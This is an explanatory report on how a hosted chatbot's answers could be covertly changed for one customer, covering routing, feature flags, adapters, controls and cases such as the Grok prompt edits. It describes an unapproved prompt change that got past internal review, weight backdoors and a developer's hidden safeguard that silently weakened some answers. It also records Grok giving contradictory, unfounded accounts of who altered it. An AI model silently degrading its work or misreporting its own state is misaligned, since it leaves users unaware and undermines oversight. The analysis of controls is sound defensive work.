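# Can an AI developer secretly change a chatbot's answers for one customer, and what would stop it?

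## How a hosted chatbot produces an answer, and who can change it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which produces text a fragment at a time, and a good deal of ordinary software around it. Most customers never have a copy of either. They send a question over the internet, and machines belonging to the developer or a cloud company produce a reply and send it back. Customers see almost nothing of how the reply is produced. The people who run this process change it all the time, to fix faults, adjust instructions or move traffic between machines. Whether one of them could secretly change it for a single customer depends on where in the process a change can take effect and who has the access to make it.

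### The path of one request

When a business's product sends a question to Claude, the family of models from the developer Anthropic, the request has to identify the account that will pay for it. Usually it carries an API key, a secret string that belongs to one account (an API is the interface through which programs, as opposed to people, use a service). Customers who buy Claude through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can sign their requests with AWS credentials instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, each request for an answer must also name the customer's workspace, a subdivision of its account. These identifiers are there for billing, permissions and usage limits, but they also give the serving system (the software and machines that receive a request, run the model and return the answer) what anyone would need to treat one customer differently, which is the customer's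 identity before the model starts its reply.

The serving system then assembles the prompt. It puts a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user usually never sees, before the customer's question, adds the earlier turns of the conversation, and sets parameters such as how long the model should reason. A customer who calls the API directly writes much of this material itself. In a finished product the developer writes it, and small edits can matter. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, instructing the model to keep most final answers to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding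 it. The change did not affect customers who used the same models through the API.

Feature flags, which switch on a behaviour for chosen accounts without a new software release, can also act at this step. The program looks up the account's settings and follows them. AWS's *Data retention* describes an innocent example on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. To decide whether it may store a customer's text, Bedrock checks the customer's project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first explicit setting it finds. Some models will not run for an account that forbids storage. The customer controls this setting, and it governs storage, not the content of answers. But changing the answers for one customer would require no machinery beyond the same kind of account lookup.

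The next step is routing, the choice of which model version or server handles the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change in how traffic was spread across servers. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw normal service. Nobody had singled out the affected users, but the episode shows that the choice of server can change an answer even when the customer requests the same model by name.

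The chosen server holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. It uses the weights and the assembled prompt to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, typically after discarding the least likely candidates, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. A fault in the sampling software can spoil an answer even when the weights are sound. Another of the 2025 bugs put stray Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

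Unlike prompts and flags, the same set of weights is shared by many customers, so an edit to it affects all of them. To target one customer through the weights, someone would have to either run a second, altered set and route that customer's requests to it, or train a backdoor into the shared set. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, which that customer's requests would have to meet. Either method takes more work than adding a line to a system prompt.

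Finally, safety filters, which are separate programs, check the question, the draft answer or both, and may block or replace text. Customers can adjust some of these filters; AWS, for example, advertises configurable content safeguards on Bedrock. The answer usually arrives with the name of a model attached, but without a list of the instructions, flags, servers and filters that shaped it.

### Covert and targeted changes

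A change is covert when nobody has told the customers whose answers it alters. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* sets a stricter test, covering models that serve some person's or state's interests without disclosure to "operators, auditors, or users". A change that a company's own auditors know about but its customers do not would meet only the first test.

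Whether a change is secret is also a separate question from whether it is authorized. A manager can approve a change that no customer hears about, and an engineer can openly make one that breaks the rules. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, covers both cases by defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications".

A change is targeted when it affects one customer or a chosen few and leaves other customers' answers as they were. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design for the servers that handle AI requests from its devices, includes a requirement called "non-targetability", which means that an attacker should be unable to target particular users' personal data without attempting to break the whole system. The requirement is meant to protect privacy, but the same idea applies to answers. If nobody could change one customer's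 answers without changing everyone's, any other customer might notice the change.

A change is much harder to discover without witnesses. Banerjee and Aarne rate a general political slant as the least worrying kind of subversion, because an evaluator can expose it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics. They worry more about backdoors, which can stay inactive throughout an evaluation. A change tied to one account is even harder for an outside tester to find. At a fault rate of 0.8%, a tester who opened 100 separate conversations would have about a 55% chance of seeing the fault at least once, assuming it affects each conversation independently. If the change applies only to somebody else's account, the tester will never see it, however many conversations they open.

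Even faults that nobody was hiding took weeks to diagnose. In 2025, early complaints looked like ordinary user feedback, Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the new line in Claude Code's prompt was one of three changes that each affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule. At first, staff could not reproduce the problem in their own use or in tests. In both cases Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the causes, but if only one customer were targeted, no other customers would report the same problem. That customer can ask the same question from a second account and compare the answers, which an outsider cannot do, but unaltered answers also differ because tokens are chosen partly at random.

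### A lone engineer, a small group, the company

Security specialists use "insider" for a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) identifies the misuse of that access as the danger. The simplest case is an engineer acting alone, who can already edit a prompt, a flag or a routing rule as part of the job. The best-known case in which a developer blamed its own staff involved changes to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Banerjee and Aarne also include junior researchers, because they handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives. It is doubtful how well developers could stop a determined insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have conceded that their present defences could not stop sophisticated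 insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

Members of a small group, unlike a person acting alone, can cover for one another. If one engineer writes a change and a friend approves it, they have satisfied a rule that requires two people. Executives make a group stronger because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, and can pass off unusual access as a business need or pressure reviewers. An executive who privately asks two engineers for a favour still counts as part of a small group, however senior she is.

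A change is authorised, and counts as the company's own act, when it goes through the company's process for approving changes, whether or not the company tells customers. Internal controls don't protect the customer from an authorised change, because nobody is misusing access and the controls are working as designed. Any restraint has to come from outside the company, from a contract, a court, an independent auditor or hardware that the customer can check. It can be hard to tell a scheming executive's decision from the company's, and the useful test is whether the decision went through the normal process or around it.

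### Who runs the machines

In a developer-hosted deployment, the developer runs the model on machines it controls and can update. Its engineers have administrative access, and each step described above is accessible to some of them.

Cloud resellers complicate this because the company that bills the customer may not be the one that operates the model. AWS sells both Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, and Claude in Bedrock, which AWS operates. Microsoft offers Claude through Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry even when it runs on Azure's hardware, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure, according to an InfoQ (2026) article on the European launch of Claude in Foundry.

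| Service | Customer buys through | Operator of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |

On Bedrock, the cloud company AWS runs the developer's model. AWS's *Data protection* describes accounts, one per developer in each region, that belong to the Bedrock team. AWS copies the developer's software into them, and the developer has no access to the accounts, to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic makes human review of conversations a condition of access to its model Claude Fable 5, but AWS staff do the reviewing, on text that AWS keeps for up to 30 days. If the arrangement works as AWS describes it, an Anthropic engineer cannot secretly add a line to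 one Bedrock customer's prompt. However, Anthropic supplies the model that AWS copies, so a backdoor trained in before delivery would be copied too. AWS's own engineers also have the administrative access that Anthropic's engineers have elsewhere, and could use it to change a customer's answers.

In a customer-controlled deployment, the model runs on systems where the customer or its contractor controls access and updates. The developer's staff can then alter only what they ship, and the customer's administrators decide when to install it. Poolside, which sells AI models for programming, documents installations like this that run the model on the customer's local graphics processors. The same software can instead call an outside API. In that case, whoever runs the API controls the answers, even though the rest of the installation is still on the customer's premises.

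### The controls

Access control limits who can see or change parts of the system, for example which engineers can edit a system prompt. This reduces the number of people who could make a covert change, but it doesn't stop the people who have access from making one.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a payroll office where the person who authorises a paycheck cannot also prepare it. A stricter version, the two-person rule, requires a second user to act before the operation can go ahead. Collusion is a known limit of separation of duties. In guidance reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST claims only that the principle lowers the risk of malicious activity "without collusion".

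An audit log records who did what and when, so that others can check it. It can reveal a secret change only afterwards, and only if someone who wasn't involved reads it, which is why the same NIST guidance says that staff who administer access should not also administer audits. Customers can keep logs too, and AWS recommends that they record user activity with its CloudTrail service, but a log of what the customer's own people did is little help in finding out what the operator did.

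Attestation is a signed hardware statement of which software a machine has loaded. In principle, it lets a customer check the operator's claims about that software without relying on the operator's word. How much the customer can check depends on what the statement covers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change when the file does, to defend against anyone swapping one set of weights for another. A checksum of the weights would not change if someone edited the system prompt. Apple's design goes further. It rules out any privileged interface that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during an outage, and any way to widen their access by loading more software while the machine is running. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the same requirements to machines in Google's cloud.

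We therefore need to use the evidence to answer two questions for each actor and each kind of deployment. Could the actor make the change, meaning that the serving system has a way to target one customer and the actor has the access to use it? If so, would any control prevent the change, or would somebody discover it afterwards?

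## What production systems already vary from one customer to another

Developers already give different accounts different answers to the same question, and their customer documentation describes much of how they do this. They vary the instructions that come before the question, the strictness of the safety filters and the choice of model, and they can also vary the weights. A targeted change would therefore use systems that exist for ordinary commercial reasons. The documentation gives much less detail about who inside the company can use those systems and whether a colleague has to approve it first, so it doesn't show that one employee could use them without review.

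### Prompts and stored memory

In a finished product, the text that the model reads before a question often depends on who is asking. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, keeps details from a user's conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Two people who type the same words can therefore give the model different input, even if neither has changed a setting.

OpenAI also attaches rules of behaviour to particular ChatGPT accounts. According to its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, control how ChatGPT responds to the teenager, with age-appropriate rules on by default, and disable memory. OpenAI did not specify whether it would apply the rules through the system prompt, a filter or a different model. With any of these methods, the same question could get different answers on the parent's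 and teenager's accounts.

Researchers at Cisco Foundation AI and Carnegie Mellon University measured how much a chatbot's answer changes when personal data is placed before the question. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. They gave 13 models fictional user profiles with financial, job-related, medical and demographic details and ran 325,000 tests, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. Eight of the models favoured more expensive products for richer users. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy profiles cost on average $198 more than those it recommended to low-income ones. When the researchers asked for the cheapest flight, Claude's gap fell to about $20, but the flights Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended to the richer user still cost $208 more.

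The models could also guess at wealth from indirect evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a gap of $175 when it had access to only two emails from a user's inbox. OpenAI objects that the version of ChatGPT tested differs from its consumer shopping product, so the dollar figures may not match what shoppers see. But the differences came from text about the user that the model could read, with no change to its weights. Anyone who can write to a customer's system prompt or stored memory can supply such text.

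### Settings attached to an account

OpenAI's Daybreak program shows in unusual detail how a feature flag can change answers. Daybreak gives vetted security professionals freer use of OpenAI's models, because questions about attacking computer systems can come from defenders as well as criminals. It has two levels, Blue and Red, and Red requires stronger verification. OpenAI's overview of the program sets out how the same model treats security questions from different accounts:

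| Model requested | No Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI's approval takes effect only after the customer's administrator enables Daybreak for a group of users or for a project, which is a subdivision of an API account. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, a request that doesn't mention Daybreak gets the standard treatment. With earlier models, such a request defaults to the highest level available to the sender. Two customers can therefore send the same request to GPT-6 Sol, and one can get a full answer while the other gets a refusal.

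The same model name can refer to different models for different customers. Developers offer aliases, which are names that point to whichever model the developer currently assigns. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide lists an alias for Daybreak Blue that points to GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Daybreak Red that points to GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access.

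The serving system can also distinguish individual users within one customer's account. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's API can give each of its users a separate identifier. If one of them sends suspicious security requests, OpenAI can suspend that user alone, after warnings and a human review. Without the identifiers, it may suspend the whole business. Quietly altering one person's answers is different from suspending them, but it would also require recognising that person among the customer's many users.

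Daybreak's documentation is fairly specific about who on the customer's side can change the setting. It also describes OpenAI's review before granting access, but not how many employees take part or whether one of them could change an account's setting alone. That depends on the developer's internal approvals, which customers can't see from the product.

Developers also divide accounts into groups when they try out new software. In an A/B test, two groups get different versions and the developer compares the results. In a canary release, a small group gets the new version first, so that faults show up before they reach everyone. Anthropic's engineers use canary groups when they deploy changes to Claude. Both practices need a rule that assigns accounts or requests to versions, and a group can have just one member.

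Customers often can't tell whether they are in such a group. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, one user claimed, without offering evidence, that the company had been A/B testing different programming models on its customers. OpenAI was switching some customers to another model at the time, but for a different reason, which it had published.

### Routing to a different model

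Developers route requests between models mainly to manage cost and load. In August 2025, ChatGPT automatically switched users to a smaller model after they sent GPT-5 Thinking 3,000 messages in a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*. Some users suspected that OpenAI was also steering expensive requests to cheaper models. By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced the model names in the main menu with three modes, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* noted that two people using ChatGPT at the same moment might get different underlying models, even though their screens looked identical.

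Companies that resell models do the same. In July 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted requests for GPT-5.3-Codex while its supplier was returning errors, and announced this on its public status page.

OpenAI has also overridden its users' choice of model for safety reasons. On September 2, 2025, it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through a question before answering. Later that month, after strong reactions from users of the older model GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the company had begun testing the system. He wrote that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked (statement reproduced in Willison,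 2025).

OpenAI had given general notice several weeks earlier, but The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only to users who asked about it. It also reported that Turley's description was broader than the original announcement, since it covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. In this case, what the user had written triggered the switch, and OpenAI was open about the policy.

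In February 2026 OpenAI went further and made routing depend on the account. Because it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, it used classifiers (programs that sort requests into categories) to look for suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts at first, though OpenAI planned to judge individual requests in most cases later. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes flag legitimate work, and customers with flagged accounts could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

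Notices to customers lagged behind the rerouting. When OpenAI published that explanation, only an early test version of its Codex command-line program told users about a switch, and the company promised notices in its other programs within days. API logs did show the name of the model that had answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, one user reported that on February 12 the model had suddenly become slower and "got very different feeling". The user turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the record of a completed response. The user later wrote that the switching had returned despite identity verification.

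This is one anonymous report, but it closely fits OpenAI's own explanation. Of all the published examples, the Codex rerouting comes nearest to a targeted change, because the system moved chosen accounts to a different model and some customers saw no notice. However, an automated classifier chose the accounts under a policy OpenAI had published, and as far as the documentation shows, no employee picked out a customer by hand.

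### Sampling settings and the faults of 2025

Customers who call a model through an API can often adjust how it chooses among possible next tokens. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always take the most probable token. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude. These two settings mostly make answers more or less varied, so they are poorly suited to planting a particular claim. But faults in the sampling software can do serious damage, and two of the three bugs in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem were of this kind.

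| Fault | Models | Services | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI | From August 5; fixes complete by September 18 |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Claude API only | August 25 to September 2 |
| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Claude API only | Late August to September 12 |

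A customer's chance of getting a bad answer depended partly on where they had bought access. The routing fault, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The sampling faults affected neither cloud service. The fix for the routing fault reached Bedrock two days after Anthropic had finished installing it on its own platform.

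The misrouting also affected many more people than the initial figure of 0.8% of requests suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is partly because people sent many messages, each of which could be misrouted. If each message had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have had about a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. But the faults were not independent, because sticky routing concentrated the bad answers on particular users.

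Anthropic's engineers took weeks to diagnose this. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect them to a routine load-balancing change made the same day. Three overlapping faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different services, so the reports looked like random variation. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which helped it pass the engineers' tests. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public status page that it had identified the causes of the reported problems (*Model output quality*, 2025).

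A workaround had hidden the third fault. In December 2024 the engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped its most probable token when it ran on TPUs (Google's AI chips) with the temperature at zero, and they installed the workaround. In August 2025 they found what they thought was the root cause, a mismatch between calculations at two levels of numerical precision. They rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the operation that finds the most probable tokens. The operation returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together). The same prompt could succeed once and then fail, and switching on a debugging tool could change the result.

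Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems. Nothing published contradicts this.

### Adding a small adapter to shared weights

A business can also have its own version of a model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the behaviour someone wants. Keeping a full set of changed weights for every customer costs a lot. Deploying separate fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, would be "prohibitively expensive", according to *LoRA* (2021). The paper's alternative, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, usually called an adapter.

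A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices, and does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by these matrices. Take one matrix, W, with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. An adapter for it consists of two much thinner matrices, A and B. If the adapter has rank 16, then A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, while B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a full grid of 8,192 by 8,192, the same shape as W, so the two can be added together:

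served matrix = W + BA

The rank limits how varied the changes can be and keeps the adapter small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values in an adapter as the rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's input and output sizes. Here that is 16 × (8,192 + 8,192), or 262,144 values. W has 8,192 × 8,192, or 67,108,864, so the adapter adds about 0.4% to the values the developer has to store for this matrix.

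The server can apply the adapter without building the combined matrix. If x is the list of numbers coming into this step, then (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax). The server can calculate Wx with the shared weights for every request, and add B(Ax) only for the requests that need it. Since Ax is a list of 16 numbers, the extra work is also about 0.4%. *DAgent* (2025) explains that a developer can either merge an adapter permanently into the weights or keep it as a separate module that plugs in when the model runs. Merging changes the answers for everyone who uses that copy of the model, while a separate module can be used for one request and left out of the next.

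A small adapter can still change a model's behaviour substantially. In the *LoRA* experiments, models with adapters performed as well as or better than fully fine-tuned ones, even though the method trained 10,000 times fewer values for GPT-3. Those models are old, but Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, still rank the method among the best of its kind and report that research on it has grown rapidly.

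A developer can therefore customise the weights for one customer without running a second copy of the whole model. Somebody still has to train the adapter and set up the serving system to load it for the right requests. The research shows that this works, but not which developers keep adapters ready for individual customers or who is allowed to install them. A check on the shared weights would give a customer little assurance about the answers unless it also covered any adapters.

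### Filters, and a safeguard that users could not see

Filters can also treat customers differently under the same general policy. For some organisations, which have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI applies additional checks to individual cybersecurity requests and may return an error partway through an answer. For customers with ordinary data retention, it mainly checks traffic over time.

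Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's help page, requests for offensive hacking techniques and many biology questions visibly switch the user to an Opus model. For API customers, the API instead marks a blocked request as a refusal, and they can set up a fallback to another model, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. Either way, the user or the customer's software can detect that a classifier has intervened.

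When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic had planned one exception, in which the model would give less effective help with developing advanced language models, including work on training systems and AI chip design, without telling the user. The company's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In the system card, a developer's description of a new model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguards limiting this help "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model (quoted in Willison, 2026).

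The passage named three possible methods: modifying the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of weights (adapters are one way to do this), and using steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. With all three methods, the user still appears to be talking to the same model. The passage gives the methods as examples, so it is unclear which of them Anthropic used. It is also unclear how much worse the answers became.

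Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics told Fortune (2026) that it broke the basic expectation that a tool will either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. The company reversed course within two days. In a statement to *Wired* that Willison quoted, it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision, which would also make these requests trigger a visible fallback to an Opus model.

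This was an authorised change in the terms used here, and the subject of the request triggered it, whoever the customer was. It is still the most direct published evidence that a leading developer can recognise chosen requests and weaken its answers to them without telling the customer. Triggering the change by account instead would not be very difficult technically, since the serving system already has the account details for each request. The system card's description of the safeguard contains no evidence about whether an employee could do this without a colleague's approval. The public learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it in one of its own documents, where Willison said the policy was "tucked away".

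## Known cases of altered answers and insider tampering

xAI has twice blamed its own staff for unapproved changes to Grok's answers, in February and May 2025. Product documentation shows only that developers have the means to vary answers. At xAI, by the company's own account, people inside a developer used those means without permission. Neither change singled out a customer, though. Anyone who used the affected product could get the altered answers, which is largely why the public found out.

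### Grok and the sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, several users of X, Elon Musk's social network, pointed out a new line in Grok's system prompt that told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see the cause of the altered answers because xAI let users read its prompts. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He blamed an unnamed employee, formerly of OpenAI, who thought the line would help and added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was never involved. Nolan describes the censorship as brief.

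If this account is right, one employee could change Grok's answers for everyone without a colleague's approval. Babuschkin still thought that "the system is working as it should", and said he was glad that xAI was keeping its prompts open. The openness helped the public catch the change but did not prevent it. It helped only because the users who read the prompt were reading the altered version. If the employee had added the line for a single account, everyone else would have read a prompt without it.

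xAI was also making approved changes to the way Grok discussed the same two men. The week before, users had shared answers in which Grok said that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and Babuschkin said the company had patched the problem. To a user, an approved patch and an unapproved line look much alike, since both simply change the answers. The public has only xAI's word for which was which.

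### Grok and South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, the widely disputed claim that white farmers there face genocide, in unrelated conversations. Users got these replies after asking how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned and what had happened in a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The news channel CNBC got similar replies to its own questions.

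Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" It answered with a passage about attacks on white farmers. She told Newsday (2025) that somebody had clearly "hard-coded" the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary at random and Grok kept making nearly identical points. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, the public noticed because of that mistake, and an edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have passed for the model's ordinary opinion.

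Newsday reported that the altered replies were fixed the same day, and by Thursday, May 15, they seemed to have stopped spreading. Late that Thursday, nearly two days after the change, xAI said that the change had violated company policy by directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It also admitted that somebody had "circumvented" its existing review of prompt changes.

This admission is more informative about controls than the February incident is. In February, Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, xAI had a review process and it failed. VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about what had changed or how it had got past the approval process. According to Engadget, xAI also did not disclose what happened to the staff responsible. The person could have been an engineer whose access allowed them to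 skip the review, an engineer whose friend approved the change, or an executive whom nobody wanted to question. Stricter technical enforcement would reliably stop only the first.

Some people doubted that a rogue employee was responsible. The replies echoed opinions that Musk had often posted, and they appeared the week the Trump administration brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. These facts are a reason to ask whether someone senior was involved, but they are not evidence that anyone was. An employee who shared Musk's views, or who wanted to embarrass him, could have made the same edit. VentureBeat suggested it might also have been an experiment that went wrong. Before xAI gave its explanation, the investor Paul Graham wrote that the behaviour looked like a bug from a recent patch, and that it would be "really bad" if the people who controlled widely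 used AIs were editing the AIs' opinions on the fly.

Grok's own statements don't help settle the matter. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, it said no. It later told a user that "some rogue employee at xAI" had changed its prompts, and when a *Rolling Stone* writer asked whether the employee was Musk, it replied that he wouldn't need to sneak around. A chatbot has no special knowledge of what happened at its developer. It produces a plausible answer from its training, its prompt and whatever it can look up, and by the time it blamed an employee, it could probably look up xAI's explanation. A customer who suspects tampering therefore learns very little by asking the chatbot.

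### What xAI promised afterwards

xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every edit, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI began to keep the first promise immediately. Newsday quoted from the published prompt that same Thursday, including the line "You are extremely skeptical." But publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the servers are running it. The other two promises concern xAI's internal procedures, which the public can't inspect. Even a long period without another incident would not show that xAI had kept them, because it might just have been lucky.

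Of the three measures, only the extra checks could prevent a targeted change. Publication and monitoring both rely on somebody noticing a problem, which was easy in May because the bot posted its strange replies in public. A monitoring team would have much less evidence if the altered answers sounded reasonable and appeared only in one customer's private conversations.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

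After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users reported that the model looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to refer to this when it cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

This behaviour doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model. A developer could train a model to defer to the company's owner, but the model might also pick up the habit without anyone intending it, for instance by treating the owner's opinions as a guide to what the company wants it to say. It is hard to tell which happened from the answers alone. The behaviour also depended on the question and not on the customer, so we can learn little from it about targeting.

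### Hidden changes that were company policy

Anthropic added a hidden safeguard to Claude Fable 5 that weakened the model's help with building advanced language models. This was company policy, not the work of a rogue employee, and it was much narrower than either change to Grok. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original system card, excerpted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Few organisations build advanced language models, so a rule based on the subject of a request can work almost like one that targets particular customers.

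Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because an invisible one could be ready sooner and target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). People who want to get past a visible safeguard can probe it, so the developer has to spend time making it robust before release. Anthropic then called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

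*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that secrecy probably makes a safeguard harder to defeat, but argues that it also makes mistakes harder to correct. Users can complain when a filter visibly blocks a harmless request, which lets the developer fix the filter, but they don't know to complain about a safeguard they can't see. The essay also warns that a developer could gradually widen a hidden safeguard, since outsiders might notice that the model had become worse but would not know why. A developer can therefore have a legitimate security reason to build a way to secretly weaken chosen answers, but customers then depend on the developer to keep its use narrow.

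Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 listed three kinds of restricted request and assured users they would be told whenever a restriction took effect. The hidden restriction appeared only in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release and centred on that paragraph.

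A few months earlier, on March 30, 2026, Anthropic had accidentally exposed another hidden mechanism by publishing a version of Claude Code with a file that let anyone reconstruct its source code. Programmer Chaofan Shou noticed and posted the reconstructed code, which was more than 512,000 lines long. Anthropic withdrew the package and blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error", according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

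The programmer alex000kim (2026), who used Claude Code daily, read its code and found a feature flag that, when on, made it ask Anthropic's server to insert decoy tool definitions into the system prompt. A tool definition describes an action the model can request, such as reading a file, but the decoys describe tools that don't exist. Their apparent purpose is to hinder distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's output. Anyone who recorded Claude Code's traffic for this would collect false material along with the real.

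The code shows that Anthropic had written the customer's side of a system for secretly adding text to prompts, with a flag to control it. The program could make the request in ordinary command-line sessions, but the code doesn't show which accounts had the flag on, what the server did when it received the request, or whether the decoys ever made a customer's answers worse. Nor does it show that Anthropic sent decoys to suspected copiers, as some descriptions of the mechanism suggest. Since the system was part of the released product, it was presumably an authorised change.

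The leaked code also treated Anthropic's employees differently from its customers. When employees used Claude Code on outside projects, a special mode instructed the model not to mention internal codenames or the name Claude Code. Customers' copies did not contain a working version of this mode. It had nothing to do with customers' answers, but it is another case of hidden instructions that depended on who was using the software.

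### The sabotage claims of November 2026

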